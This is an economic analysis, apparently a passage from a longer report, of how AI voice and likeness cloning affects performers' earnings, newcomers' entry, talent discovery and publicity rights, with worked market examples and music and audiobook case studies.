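None of this evidence puts a dollar value on a clone's work, but the invented market shows how much a lower value would matter. Suppose again that only the star has a clone, and that buyers value a job at $1,200 from the star in person, $900 from one of the ninety ordinary performers, and $850 from the clone. The clone would then be buyers' last choice if every option had the same price.

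The clone still wins most of the work. An ordinary performer won't work for less than $500, which leaves the buyer $400 ahead. The clone leaves the buyer equally far ahead at $450, so it can win the job by charging a few cents less. It takes all 780 jobs from the ninety ordinary performers and brings in $351,000. The star does 20 jobs in person at $800, and the second tier keeps its 200 jobs at $600. Together, the star's and the clone's work brings in $367,000 of the $487,000 that buyers spend, or 75 percent.

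The star could cut the clone's price further to compete for the second tier's jobs too. But second-tier performers would go as low as $500 to keep those jobs, so the star would have to charge less than $350 for the clone on every job and would earn less overall. A flawed clone therefore puts only the ordinary performers out of work, whereas the perfect clone displaced everybody.

Because the clone costs nothing to run, the star can profitably undercut the ninety as long as buyers value the clone's work at more than $400.

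| Value of the clone's work | Clone's price | Jobs in the star's voice | Income of the star's side | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clone | – | 20 | $16,000 | 3% |
| $850 | $450 | 800 | $367,000 | 75% |
| $600 | $200 | 800 | $172,000 | 59% |
| $450 | $50 | 800 | $55,000 | 31% |
| $400 or less | – | 20 | $16,000 | 3% |

When the clone's value drops from $850 to $450, the star's income falls by 85 percent, but none of the ninety get their jobs back. Audiences' dislike of clones therefore limits the concentration of income much more than the concentration of use, until it is strong enough to keep the clone out altogether. A ban like Douyin's keeps the clone out immediately.

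Li Jiaqi's plan to use a clone on the night shift resembles the $850 case, in which the star works the best-paid hours in person and a cheaper clone covers the rest. If effort counts as well as money, the star in the example would do even better to give the clone the last 20 jobs too. Each pays $300 more than the star's minimum, while the clone earns $450 without the star having to work. That may be short-sighted, since a star who stops performing may soon lose their popularity.

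This star has little to lose from overexposure, earning only $16,000 in person. A film actor who gets $10 million a picture has much more at risk. If a year of cheap clone work lowered that fee by 5 percent, the actor would lose $500,000 on the next film, more than the clone earned. The biggest stars may therefore have the most reason to restrict the use of their clones.

A flawed clone is also more exposed to competition from free generic voices. If a generic voice were worth $800 a job, the clone could charge only $50, and no human, not even the star, could get $500. But experiments by Yuan's and Qi's teams suggest that a famous clone does better than an anonymous one, at least in selling and customer service.

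## How cloning can help new and niche performers enter

The invented market with 1,000 jobs had a fixed set of 101 performers, so nobody new could enter it. In real markets, newcomers can use cloning to perform in a star's voice or to offer their own voice in more languages and formats. They can also create a fictional singer or narrator with a generic synthetic voice. All three make entry cheaper, but they differ in who gets the audience and the money.

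### Borrowing a star's voice

In April 2023, an anonymous songwriter called Ghostwriter977 released "Heart on My Sleeve", an original song that used AI copies of Drake's and The Weeknd's voices. According to Quartz, it had 600,000 plays on Spotify and 15 million views on TikTok before streaming services removed it. Billboard estimated that it might have earned $9,400 worldwide, but after the removal it was doubtful whether the songwriter would receive that money.

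He said he had worked as a ghostwriter for very little money. This song got him noticed, and the head of the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, contacted him. But he stayed anonymous, and his next release used the voices of two other famous rappers, so it is hard to say how many listeners would have followed him to a song in his own voice.

"I Run", a hit by the British dance project Haven, gives a partial answer because it came out twice, first with an AI-altered voice and then with a human singer. Clips of the song spread on TikTok in October 2025, and many people thought they were hearing the British singer Jorja Smith. The voice was that of Harrison Walker, one of the producers, who had altered it with Suno's software. The Fader's *HAVEN. vs. Jorja Smith* (2025) reports that Haven used Smith's name as a hashtag and played along with the speculation, although Smith said it wasn't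 her. Plays in the United States rose from about 290,000 over four days to more than 3.5 million over the same days a week later.

Streaming services then removed the song. Spotify said it had paid no royalties on it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jorja Smith’s label FAMM seeks share of royalties*. Haven re-recorded the song with Kaitlin Aragon, a singer far less famous than Smith, and that version reached number nine in Britain. So the song could hold an audience without a star's voice, though it might not have found one so quickly without the rumour. The removal and the dispute also gave the second version free publicity.

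Walker and his co-producer, Jacob Donaghue, say they asked the software for "soulful vocal samples" and never named Smith. If that is true, they benefited from her fame without setting out to clone her. Haven's representatives later asked whether she would sing on a remix. Her label, FAMM, ignored the request and is now seeking a share of the royalties. According to Complete Music Update, there may also be a legal case that Walker misled the public about who was singing.

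Since April 2023, the Canadian singer Grimes has let anyone release songs in her voice through a tool called Elf.Tech if they share the royalties on the recording. CreateSafe, which built the tool with her, sets an equal split. Herrera (2026), in *Grimes says AI can make music*, reports that she finds the arrangement freeing when people are cloning voices anyway.

*Pop Star Invites AI Imitation* reports that by 24 May 2023, people who took up the offer had made more than 15,000 vocal tracks and submitted more than 300 finished songs to streaming services. Later that year, her manager, Daouda Leonard, claimed in Music Business Worldwide's *Generative AI is set to revolutionize the music business* that hundreds of songs were going out every day. He hoped for 10,000 releases by the end of the year. At 200 songs a day, that would take only seven weeks, so the daily figure may be an exaggeration.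 He gave no figures for royalties.

Grimes let newcomers use her cloned voice and gave them a way to reach her team. Water & Music's *How we made an official GrimesAI banger*, an account by people who made a song with that voice, says the project was as much about distribution as creation. Producers could release a song independently with Grimes as a featured artist, but those who submitted it through her official channel knew that her team would at least hear it. They also had to bring their own material, because the distributor TuneCore doesn't accept covers of copyrighted songs in her cloned voice.

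Suppose 100 producers each release a song in Grimes's voice, and each song earns $1,000 in recording royalties. Each producer gets $500 and Grimes gets $50,000, so she receives half of the money even though her voice is on every song. If she let the producers use her voice for free, it would be just as widespread, but they would get the whole $100,000.

This kind of entry helps writers and producers but probably hurts unknown singers. A producer who once needed a vocalist can now use a clone of a famous voice instead. Haven hired Aragon to sing on "I Run" only after streaming services took down the AI version, and would have had much less reason to hire her if they had left it up.

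### Cloning one's own voice

Performers who clone their own voice don't have to share the proceeds with a star, and they build an audience under their own name.

Suppose two authors read their own audiobooks in English and have translations ready in nine other languages. Hiring a narrator costs $2,000 per language, while an edition in the author's cloned voice costs $100. Each foreign edition would bring in $30,000 for the well-known author and $300 for the little-known one. Without cloning, only the well-known author would profit from these editions. With cloning, the little-known author makes $200 on each edition, or $1,800 in total. The well-known author saves $1,900 on each, or $17,100 in total.

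The clone is worth more than nine times as many dollars to the well-known author as to the little-known one. But the well-known author's books were already on sale in all ten languages, so only the little-known author reaches new listeners. The well-known author's share of the two authors' combined foreign revenue falls from 100 percent to 99 percent.

If 100 little-known authors do the same, and each still brings in $300 per edition, the well-known author's share falls to 50 percent. Many small entrants can therefore make a market much less concentrated even though none of them earns much. But if listeners have no more time or money to spend, each new edition takes sales from the others, and many of the hundred may bring in less than $300.

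An unknown cook can now get videos dubbed on YouTube for free, but viewers abroad won't recognise the cook as they would Jamie Oliver. Quality may also be a bigger problem for small performers. A star can pay someone to check a Korean audiobook, but an author who expects to earn $200 from it can't, and may never find out that the software mispronounced the heroine's name. Many niche performers also have the kinds of voice or accent that instant clones copy worst.

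### Who gained when an image model leaked

A Chinese market for drawings offers some evidence on who benefits when a cheap tool suddenly becomes available to everyone. In October 2022, hackers released NovelAI's image model, which produced anime-style pictures. It didn't imitate any particular artist, so this was not a case of cloning. In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) examined the release's effect on Mihuashi, a platform where customers commission artists, by comparing orders for full-body character drawings, which the model could produce, with orders for wallpapers, which it was unlikely to draw well.

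According to the study, artists who had joined Mihuashi before the leak gained 116 percent more orders and 65 percent more revenue. But those figures are coefficients from a regression on logarithms, and converting them properly gives increases of about 220 percent in orders and 93 percent in revenue. These established artists therefore completed roughly three times as many orders at about 60 percent of the old price.

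After the leak, newcomers won only 2.6 percent of the orders and 2 percent of the revenue, so their orders were worth about a fifth less on average than established artists' orders. One possible reason for their small share is that customers usually ask for changes and the model couldn't make small corrections by itself, so customers still needed an artist and mostly chose established ones. Today's image programs can edit a picture on request, so established artists' advantage has probably shrunk.

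The result is limited evidence about stars, because "established artist" here means anyone who had registered before October 2022, from the busiest illustrator on the platform to a student who had joined in September. The data also end in February 2023, less than five months after the leak, and the study doesn't report what share of work new arrivals win in an ordinary five months. Even without AI, that share might have been only 2 or 3 percent.

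The size of the increase is also uncertain because the study compares only two kinds of drawing. Anything else that raised demand for characters but not wallpapers that winter would look like an effect of the leak. Still, most of the growth came from people ordering cheap pictures for personal use, while commercial orders changed much less. Cheap voice clones may attract similar customers, such as a family that wants its own history read aloud. Most of that work could go to narrators who already have a profile on a hiring site.

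### Inventing a performer

The best-known invented singer is Xania Monet, an R&B act created by Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi. According to Luminate, Monet was the first AI artist to appear on a Billboard radio chart, reaching the top 30 for adult R&B in 2025. Jones, a newcomer, reportedly received an advance of $3 million.

Other chart successes are less impressive than they sound. The AI country act Breaking Rust topped Billboard's country chart for digital song sales in one week of November 2025, with about 2,500 sales. Morgan Wallen had topped the same chart with 5,200 a year earlier, and Luke Combs with 11,100 in 2020. Few people still buy downloads, so a song can reach number one with few sales.

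Of the AI acts that Luminate examined, only Monet reached the top 3 percent of American artists. Even that is a modest achievement, because so many artists have hardly any listeners.

An invented performer may also be based partly on a real one. The singer Victoria Monét found Xania Monet's resemblance to her "uncanny", though she wasn't certain that the AI was trained on her music. Listeners can't check whether it was, but if so, the voice is closer to a clone than to a generic one.

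Far more AI music never comes close to charting. The French streaming service Deezer counts the fully AI-generated tracks it receives. The April 2025 count comes from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, and the November count from Deezer (2025). The 2026 figures come from Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* and the law firm Venable (2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

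| Month | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | about 91,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | about 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | about 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |

As far as Deezer's software can detect, AI music has added to what people were already uploading, and the number of other tracks has barely changed.

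Few people listen to AI music on Deezer. NE Herald reports that AI tracks get 1 to 3 percent of plays on the platform, and that the company classes 85 percent of those plays as fraudulent. Genuine plays of AI music therefore make up 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all plays. Measuring new performers' audience by raw play counts would overstate it almost sevenfold.

Fraudulent plays come from programs that play tracks repeatedly to collect royalties. Venable describes uploaders who combine these programs with misleading artist pages and very short tracks. The fraud is profitable because services divide a fixed pool of money according to plays. Suppose a service shares $1,000 among 100,000 genuine plays, or one cent each. If a fraudster adds 25,000 fake plays, the rate falls to 0.8 cents and the fraudster collects $200. A star with 10,000 plays loses $20, and a beginner with 100 plays loses 20 cents.

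Stars and beginners both lose a fifth of their royalties, so the fraud makes performers poorer without changing how they split the rest of the money. Deezer says it doesn't pay for the fake plays it detects. About 8 percent of all plays on Deezer were fraudulent in 2025, according to Music In Africa, which means at least two-thirds of the fake plays were on tracks that weren't AI-generated.

Deezer's figures partly reflect its policy of keeping AI tracks out of its recommendations, which RouteNote credits for some of the low listening. A service that recommended AI tracks as freely as other music would probably see more plays. Deezer has an interest in showing that its measures work, but even if they had cut genuine listening by four-fifths, AI music would have had at most about 2 percent of plays without them.

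### What a free generic voice does to a star's price

A generic voice can reduce a star's earnings even if the star loses no jobs to it. In the market with 1,000 jobs, a star with the only clone could charge almost $700 a job when the alternative was a human. The clone's work is worth $1,200 to a buyer, so if buyers can get a generic voice worth $900 for free, the star can charge just under $300.

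The star's income falls from $700,000 to about $300,000, even though the star's clone still does every job. The benefit goes to buyers, who are each $900 ahead instead of $500. No newcomer earns anything, because the generic voice is free and no human charging $500 can compete with it.

So far, every buyer would pay more for the star. Suppose instead that 300 of the 1,000 buyers value the star's clone and the generic voice equally, at $900. They take the generic voice because it is free. The star keeps the other 700 jobs and earns $210,000. The star's share of use drops to 70 percent, but the star still receives all the money that performers earn.

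Newcomers earn money only when some buyers prefer them to the free voice. Suppose those 300 buyers are split into three niches of 100, such as local history, Welsh poetry and model railways, and each niche has a newcomer whose clone is worth $1,000 to each buyer. Each newcomer can charge just under $100 and earn about $10,000.

| Case | Star's price | Star's jobs | Star's income | Newcomers' income |
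|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the star has a clone | $700 | 1,000 | $700,000 | $0 |
| A generic voice is free | $300 | 1,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| 300 buyers don't care whose voice it is | $300 | 700 | $210,000 | $0 |
| Newcomers' clones suit those 300 better | $300 | 700 | $210,000 | $30,000 |

In the last case, the star has 70 percent of the jobs and 87.5 percent of the income. Each newcomer makes more than twice the roughly $4,300 that the ninety lowest-ranked performers averaged before cloning, without spending any time performing. But only three people earn this, and their income depends entirely on being worth more to their buyers than a free alternative.

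### Getting in without getting heard

One objection is that cheaper production doesn't solve performers' main problem, which is finding listeners. Anyone could already upload a song for very little money, and most tracks on streaming services get hardly any plays. If cloning doubles the number of tracks, the average newcomer may be even harder to find.

Recommendation software can help listeners find niche performers. A listener in Lima who would love Welsh poetry is unlikely to come across it by chance, but software can suggest it based on what they already play. The comparison of online and catalogue shopping supports this.

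The company that runs the software decides what it promotes, though. Deezer doesn't promote AI tracks, so an honest newcomer with a fully AI-generated album goes unrecommended along with the fraudsters. The Fader argues that TikTok rewards whatever people react to, which favors songs that sound enough like a star to start an argument. A newcomer's best strategy there may be to imitate someone famous.

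Audiences may also start to avoid AI music. Robert Kyncl, who runs Warner Music Group, predicted in June 2026 that a flood of AI music would send people looking for services that carry only human work, according to Herrera. He has an interest in that outcome because Warner's catalogue is mostly human. But 44 percent of American music listeners told Luminate they would be less interested in music if they knew generative AI had produced it. The Dayton studies suggest the real loss of listeners may be smaller.

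Newcomers have a better chance in niche markets. Someone who wants an Estonian audiobook about canal boats can't choose a famous narrator, because no star has recorded one. But a star with a voice clone could produce that edition too, at almost no cost. Newcomers are safest where listeners want something besides a good voice, such as a narrator who knows about canals.

Liang and Lu's mathematical model of AI generation supports the same conclusion. In their model, feeding a system's output back into it produces nothing that the system couldn't already make. If an invented singer's voice is a blend of existing ones, anybody with the same software and training data can make a similar voice, so its creator can't charge much for it. This may affect Jones less than most creators of AI singers if listeners come for her writing, which other people can't generate just by choosing a similar voice.

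## Working performers below the stars and the discovery of talent

Narrators, dubbing actors, session singers, radio voices and game actors depend on the kind of job that a star's clone would take in the market with 1,000 jobs. Many say they are already losing work to AI. So far, most of that work seems to have gone to generic voices or to copies of the performers themselves, neither of which gives stars more work. The losses could still help today's stars in the long run, because employers and audiences discover new stars through small jobs, and fewer new stars would mean less competition.

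### How much work performers have lost

The most quoted figure comes from a 2026 survey by the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), an American body that campaigns for laws on AI. In that survey, 21 percent of voice actors said they had knowingly lost work to synthetic voices, according to a press release in KBEW 98 Country's *Nearly 15 percent of Voice Actors Say They Have Lost Jobs*. Enterprise DNA's *Voice Actors Head to DC as AI Job Losses Hit 21 Percent* (2026) gives the previous year's figure as 14 percent.

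NAVA's *The State of Voiceover* (2026) had 1,379 responses from people who saw the survey on social media, in voice-over groups or through a contact list of about 4,000. The 2025 edition had 1,305. Chance would almost never produce a seven-point rise between random samples of that size, but these people chose to take part, and an actor who has just lost a client to AI has more reason to answer than one who hasn't. The figure also counts someone who lost one small job the same as someone who lost half their income, and it doesn't separate games from advertising or narration.

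The figure depends on actors knowing that they lost work to AI, so it could be too low or too high. According to NAVA, some actors found out when clients told them that a synthetic voice was faster and cheaper, some when they heard a copy of their own voice, and others when the work from a client stopped. Some in the last group may be blaming AI for work that would have stopped anyway. Other actors may have lost jobs to AI without learning why.

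British surveys are older and mostly record opinions. In the University of Glasgow's *Audiovisual performers under threat from AI and low earning*, 69.3 percent of screen performers said that initial fees were losing value, and 19 percent had been asked for images or audio to make a digital replica. CREATe's *UK Audiovisual Performers* (2024) reports a sample of 2,469 members of BECS, a society that collects payments for performers. Fees can lose value for reasons unrelated to AI, so the survey is more useful as a baseline than as evidence of AI's effects. Median earnings were £17,500 a year, less than full-time work at the minimum wage pays, so many performers could not afford to lose much work.

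In 2024, the Institute for the Future of Work's CREAATIF project, run with universities and four unions, collected the views of 335 creative workers. According to Rareform Audio's *Generative AI impact on creative jobs*, 68 percent of them felt less secure in their jobs because of generative AI, and 61 percent thought others valued their work less.

The evidence for session singers is thinner still. In January 2026, five British creators' groups, including the actors' union Equity, published *Brave New World*. MLex's *Generative AI leading to new kind of industrial collapse* (2026) repeats that report's claim that musicians report incomes dropping by half, but doesn't give the number of musicians. *Brave New World* is a campaign document that draws on the groups' own surveys from 2023 to 2025, as The Stage's *On the brink* (2026) explains.

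Records of actual hiring avoid some of these problems, though they cover freelance work in general. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer* describes a study of an online platform after new AI software came out in 2022. Freelancers in the occupations most exposed to AI got 2 percent fewer contracts and earned 5 percent less, so the average contract paid about 3 percent less. Experienced freelancers did worse than others.

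Siddiq and Zhang (2026) found that in the kinds of work most exposed to AI, clients on such platforms came to care less about skill and experience and more about price. Demand moved towards cheaper workers, which is the reverse of a superstar effect. If voice work goes the same way, the average narrator's problem will be that clients no longer care who is reading.

### Whose voice takes the job

Generic AI voices are the most likely cause of losses in routine work, where any clear voice will do. In an older statement reported by ArtsProfessional, an Equity official said that e-learning, phone menus and call-waiting messages were most at risk, and that this work can make up a large part of a voice actor's income.

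Radio and audiobooks may be next. In a blind test reported by Coats (2026) in *Study*, 1,326 weekly radio listeners scored AI and human voice-overs nearly the same, but their reactions diverged once they learned which was which. *Who cares about artificial intelligence* (2026), an experiment at the University of Vienna, found only modest differences in how people judged AI and human audiobook narration, and called AI voices a "viable substitute".

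In SSRS's *Surprise, many people prefer AI audiobooks, new study finds* (2026), 1,005 fiction listeners heard excerpts without knowing that some were AI-generated, and rated an AI production with several voices above human narration. Spoken, which makes these productions, paid for the study. Listeners may also have liked hearing a different voice for each character, rather than the AI voices themselves.

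Some performers lose work to clones of their own voices. An actor quoted in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), a study of harms from synthetic voices, recorded a job and expected to return for pickups, the short re-recordings made after a main session. The company made the pickups with a clone of the actor's voice instead. OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Causes Economic Harm to Chinese Voice Actors* (2026) records unauthorised copying of voices and lost contracts in China.

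The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 (2026) profiles one of the Chinese actors, Shen Anyu, who began narrating short videos around 2020. At first he earned two or three yuan per 100 characters, or 200 to 300 yuan for 10,000 characters, about a day's reading. As he found regular clients, his rate rose to about ten yuan per 100 characters, or about 1,000 yuan a day. In November 2023, a friend sent him a film commentary that sounded like his voice but that he had never recorded. Copies then turned up on well-known accounts. His parents heard the videos and thought he was doing very well, but his orders and income had fallen sharply.

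Shen's case shows that an ordinary performer's voice can spread while their income falls. A platform offered to buy the rights to his voice for a single payment. He refused because he expected unlimited copies to leave him without work.

Child actors could lose work to a clone of an earlier child's voice. *UK Agents and Actors Rally Against AI Clauses in Contracts* (Knapp, 2026) reports that more than 900 people signed an open letter against AI clauses in child voice actors' contracts. When a cartoon runs for years, its producers have to recast the young characters as the actors' voices change. A clone could keep the first child's voice indefinitely, and the children who would have taken over the part would never get their start. In that case the character is famous, but the child behind the voice may be almost unknown.

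Evidence that clones of famous people have taken ordinary performers' jobs is much harder to find. Koenig could trace entertainers' job losses to television, whereas NAVA's 21 percent figure doesn't separate celebrity clones from other synthetic voices. A star's clone would most directly replace another performer in dubbing, but the makers of *Ramayana* say they used human voices.

Presenters have some protection because audiences are attached to them as people. Coats (2026), in *Two-Thirds of US Podcast Fans Would Sour on an AI Host Swap*, reports that 66 percent of weekly podcast users in the United States would feel deceived, upset, sceptical or betrayed if a favourite host were swapped for an AI. Some would no doubt keep listening, but the risk of that reaction should discourage producers from replacing hosts with generic voices and famous hosts from using clones to present extra shows.

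### Why employers try too few novices

Employers had reasons to avoid unknown performers long before AI. In *Superstars and Mediocrities*, Terviö (2009) assumes that nobody can tell how talented a novice is until the novice has done the job, and that everyone in the industry can see it afterward. Performers can't bind themselves to one employer for a whole career, so rivals can hire away anyone who turns out to be good. Novices can't afford to pay for their own trial, which might mean financing a film.

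In the market with 1,000 jobs, before cloning, an ordinary performer did work worth $900 for a fee of $500, which left the buyer $400 ahead. Suppose a novice's work has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $1,200 and is otherwise worth $800. It is worth $840 on average, so a buyer who pays the novice the same $500 can expect to be $340 ahead, $60 less than with the ordinary performer.

The trial is well worth its cost to the industry as a whole. A novice who turns out to be worth $1,200 adds $300 more per later job than an ordinary performer, or $6,000 over a year of 20 jobs. A one-in-ten chance of $6,000 is worth $600, ten times the cost of the trial. But once other buyers have seen the novice's talent, they bid the fee up to $800, so the whole $6,000 goes to the performer. The buyer who took the risk is no better off than the buyers who waited, so no buyer has a reason to go first.

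Terviö's model rules out two offers a novice could make. A novice who could live on less might offer to do the first job for $440, or might promise to keep working for the same buyer at a low fee, which is roughly how a record contract for several albums works.

Terviö describes performers like those worth $900 as mediocre, meaning that they are better than the average novice but not by enough to justify keeping novices out. Known stars earn more because employers have discovered so few rivals to them. High incomes in entertainment may therefore come from the way the industry finds talent, even if talent is not especially scarce. In the model, the problem is worst where talent is hard to judge in advance and production is expensive.

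### A test with football managers

Peeters, Szymanski and Terviö (2022), in *The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market*, tested the idea on four decades of data about managers in English football, where public results let researchers estimate how good a manager is. When clubs hired an experienced manager, they got someone worse than the average recent novice more than a fifth of the time. An earlier version of the paper, *The inefficient advantage of experience in the market for football managers* (2017), estimated this share at around a quarter.

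About 40 percent of the experienced hires were mediocre by a stricter standard, meaning they fell below the hiring threshold that would maximize the profession's average ability in the long run. Replacing them with novices would raise that average by 0.1 standard deviations. The Erasmus School of Economics' *Are coaches of top-tier football clubs actually mediocre?* reports that Peeters equates this gain to two or three managers of the calibre of Jürgen Klopp or Pep Guardiola in each generation.

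The 2009 model can explain why a buyer prefers a performer known to be worth $900 to a novice who averages $840, but not why anyone would prefer a performer known to be worth $820. Peeters and colleagues suggest that clubs short of money make hires like that because a terrible appointment could ruin them, so they accept a lower average value in return for certainty. Erasmus School of Economics notes that the preference is found mainly at clubs with small budgets. A small publisher that can't survive a failed audiobook might choose a known narrator over a novice who is better on average for the same reason.

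A football club has one manager at a time, so a mediocre one keeps somebody else out of the job. Leading film roles and presenting jobs are similar. The comparison fits recorded music less well, because a fading singer doesn't stop a beginner from uploading a song.

### What clones do to the cost of a first chance

Cloning makes the known alternatives to hiring a novice more attractive. The table shows a buyer's expected net gain in each case, using the earlier prices.

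| Case | With the best alternative | With the novice | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cloning | $400 | $340 | $60 |
| Only the star has a clone | $500 | $340 | $160 |
| Everyone has a free clone, including the novice | $1,000 | $840 | $160 |
| A generic voice worth $900 is free, and the novice works in person | $900 | $340 | $560 |

Generic AI voices do the most damage because they can take the jobs where someone might have discovered a novice's talent.

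On the other hand, Terviö's problem arises only if novices can't pay for their own trial. A beginner who can make an audiobook for $100 doesn't need an employer to take the risk, and keeps any gains that result.

Such a trial is worth making if *p* × *G* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the novice turns out better than everyone already available, *G* is what the novice would then earn, and *c* is the cost of the trial. Cloning increases *G*, because a successful novice can take far more jobs, and it lowers the production costs in *c*. But it also reduces *p* over time, because performers with clones never need to retire.

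Suppose ten newcomers enter a new field each year, everyone agrees about who is best, and beating the best is worth $50,000. If careers last 30 years, the field levels off at 300 performers, and a newcomer about whom nothing is known has a 1-in-300 chance of being the best of them. A $100 trial is worth its cost if that chance is better than 1 in 500, so with 30-year careers it is always worthwhile. If clones keep every performer available forever, the field reaches 500 after 50 years, and after that a trial costs more than it is worth.

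| Cost of a trial | Chance needed | How long trials pay with 30-year careers | How long they pay if nobody leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1 in 2,500 | always | 250 years |
| $100 | 1 in 500 | always | 50 years |
| $1,000 | 1 in 50 | 5 years | 5 years |

If trials are cheap enough, performers who never leave take a very long time to shut out newcomers. Their effect is probably weaker still, because tastes change and old voices can go out of fashion. A newcomer in a niche also has to beat only the performers in that niche.

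The $1,000 trial is the discouraging case, and it remains possible even when production is cheap, because *c* includes the cost of getting a fair hearing. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) examined self-published genre fiction, where anyone can publish for very little money. As AI titles filled the catalogue, revenue per book fell, even among books with no detected AI text. It rose in fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, which AI reached latest and least, so a market-wide slump is unlikely to explain the fall. The study covers written books, but new narrators face similar conditions because they also rely on shared rankings and on audiences who tend to return to names they know.

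Cheap trials should therefore favor newcomers where production used to be the main expense and people are willing to try performers they don't know, as many listeners to songs are. Known performers should have the advantage where attention is hard to get, or where the rest of the production is still expensive. Casting an unknown actor as the lead in a $50 million film is a $50 million trial, however little it costs to clone the actor's face, and cloning somebody famous lets the producer avoid that trial.

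Companies' rules also affect beginners' opportunities. Audible sells labelled audiobooks read by its own "Virtual Voice", but ACX, the marketplace through which most independent titles reach Audible, still barred AI narration in early 2026, according to The New Publishing Standard (2026). The ban kept beginners from using ACX to test clones of their own voices, but it also preserved small jobs there for those who read aloud themselves. Those jobs reveal more about talent than cloned narration does, because text-to-speech software supplies much of a clone's delivery, so an employer who hears only the clone learns little about whether the person can act.

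### Old music and dead performers

Recordings already let old performances compete with new ones, so music gives a hint of what happens when performers never leave the market. American streams of tracks released within the previous 18 months fell by 1.6 percent in 2025, according to Hypebot's *106,000-a-Day Deluge*, while streams of all music worldwide rose by 9.6 percent.

This is weak evidence that established performers are crowding out newcomers. The figures sort tracks by release date, so a veteran's latest single counts as new and a beginner's two-year-old debut counts as old. The stock of older music also grows every year, while the window for new music stays at 18 months. New stars have kept appearing for a century, even though listeners could buy records by dead singers throughout that time. However, a clone that keeps releasing songs would be a tougher competitor than a back catalogue.

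Few dead performers have appeared in new roles. Audrey Hepburn, who died in 1993, appeared in a chocolate advertisement in 2013, and Peter Cushing, who died in 1994, returned in a Star Wars film in 2016. The Economist noted in 2018 that such cases were still rare enough to make the news. ElevenLabs can now offer Judy Garland's voice for as long as the rights holder agrees.

Whether these performers keep newcomers out depends on whom the producers would otherwise have hired. Cushing was recreated for a part he had already played, so the producers would probably have hired an actor who looked like him. An advertiser that wants Audrey Hepburn is paying for fame, so the job in the chocolate commercial would more likely have gone to a living star than to an unknown.

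## Legal rights over a voice and face, and whom they enrich

In the market with 1,000 jobs, the star could charge for a clone because nobody else could sell one. Suppose instead that the law lets anyone clone anyone. Several companies copy the star's voice from old recordings and compete to sell it. A clone costs nothing to run, so they bid the price down to zero. Buyers use the star's voice for all 1,000 jobs and get work worth $1,200 for free. The star earns nothing, having lost even the 20 jobs that used to need a performance in person.

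| Rule | Star's price | Jobs in the star's voice | Star's income | Each buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may clone anyone | $800 | 20 | $16,000 | $400 |
| Only the star has a clone, and controls it | $700 | 1,000 | $700,000 | $500 |
| Everyone has a clone and controls it | $200 | 1,000 | $200,000 | $1,000 |
| Anyone may clone anyone | $0 | 1,000 | $0 | $1,200 |

The star's voice is used for every job in the last three rows, so use is equally concentrated in all of them. The rows differ in how the benefit is split between the star and buyers. A right of publicity therefore affects concentration of income much more than concentration of use. In the last row, performers earn nothing, so there is no income to concentrate.

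Even a poor copy of a star can take work from performers if it is free, and the less famous lose work first. Hiring an ordinary performer leaves a buyer at most $400 ahead, so the buyer will use the free copy instead if it is worth more than $400 to them. If it is worth more than $500, it also replaces second-tier performers, and above $700 it replaces the star.

The star's right can even protect some of those performers. When the star controlled a flawed clone worth $850, charging $450 for it was most profitable, and the second tier kept its 200 jobs. If anyone can supply the same clone for free, the second tier loses those jobs too.

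### Whether stars need a legal right to get rich

The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine, critics of patents and copyright, argue that entertainers can become very rich without any monopoly. *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* (Clement 2002) explains their work on stars. In their model, cheaper copying at first raises all entertainers' pay at the same rate. As copying improves further, the least efficient entertainers drop out of the market. Eventually the best one serves everybody and earns far more than rivals who are almost as good.

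Stars can earn money in this model because somebody has to buy the original performance before anyone can copy it. Copying also takes time, so the first copies are scarce, and a company will pay the performer for an early one because it can sell further copies while the price is still high.

Cloning weakens both parts of the argument. A company that wants a new reading in a famous narrator's voice can clone the voice from an old audiobook instead of paying the narrator to record it. The theory still explains how a star could get rich from recordings in a world without copyright, but it doesn't show that the star could get rich from clones made by strangers.

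A star could still profit from a head start. If the star sold the only clone for three months before copies appeared, it would do 250 jobs at $700 each and bring in $175,000. With a head start of one week, it would do about 19 jobs and bring in roughly $13,000, less than the star earned before cloning. The star needs a lead of about eight days to match those earlier earnings, and buyers who know the price is about to collapse may wait. A well-known star may have no lead at all, because the star's recordings are already public and software can clone a voice from them in minutes.

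### Arguments for the right, and Madow's objection

One argument for a right of publicity is that people won't develop a skill if strangers can take the proceeds. The US Supreme Court relied on this argument in 1977 in the case of Hugo Zacchini, a human cannonball. A television station had shown his whole 15-second act on the news. The court compared his right to a patent or copyright, which rewards people for making something the public wants.

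This argument applies to beginners as well as stars. If anyone could clone a successful voice for free, voice work would pay almost nothing, so even a novice who could try out for $20 would lose money. People would still sing for pleasure, or to sell concert tickets, but few would train as narrators.

The law professors William Landes and Richard Posner made a different argument in 2003, that someone has to prevent overuse. In the earlier example of overexposure, each job made the star worth 20 cents less to every buyer, so a star who controlled the clone stopped at 500 jobs and earned $50,000. If anyone may use the voice, each buyer uses it as long as it is even slightly better than the alternative, and ignores the harm to everyone else. The voice ends up on all 1,000 jobs and is then worth no more than a second-tier voice.

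In this case the right halves the concentration of use but raises the concentration of income. It costs buyers nothing, because the $50,000 comes from value that overuse would have destroyed. But it isn't clear how quickly audiences tire of a real voice, and if they hardly tire, this argument for the right is weak.

The argument from dignity doesn't depend on money. A person may reasonably object to hearing their own voice promote a politician they despise, even if the advertisement doesn't harm their career. This is a good reason to require consent from everyone, famous or not. It is a weaker reason to let heirs or companies own somebody's voice, and the law professor Jennifer Rothman has warned that a right people can sell may leave them with less control over their own identity.

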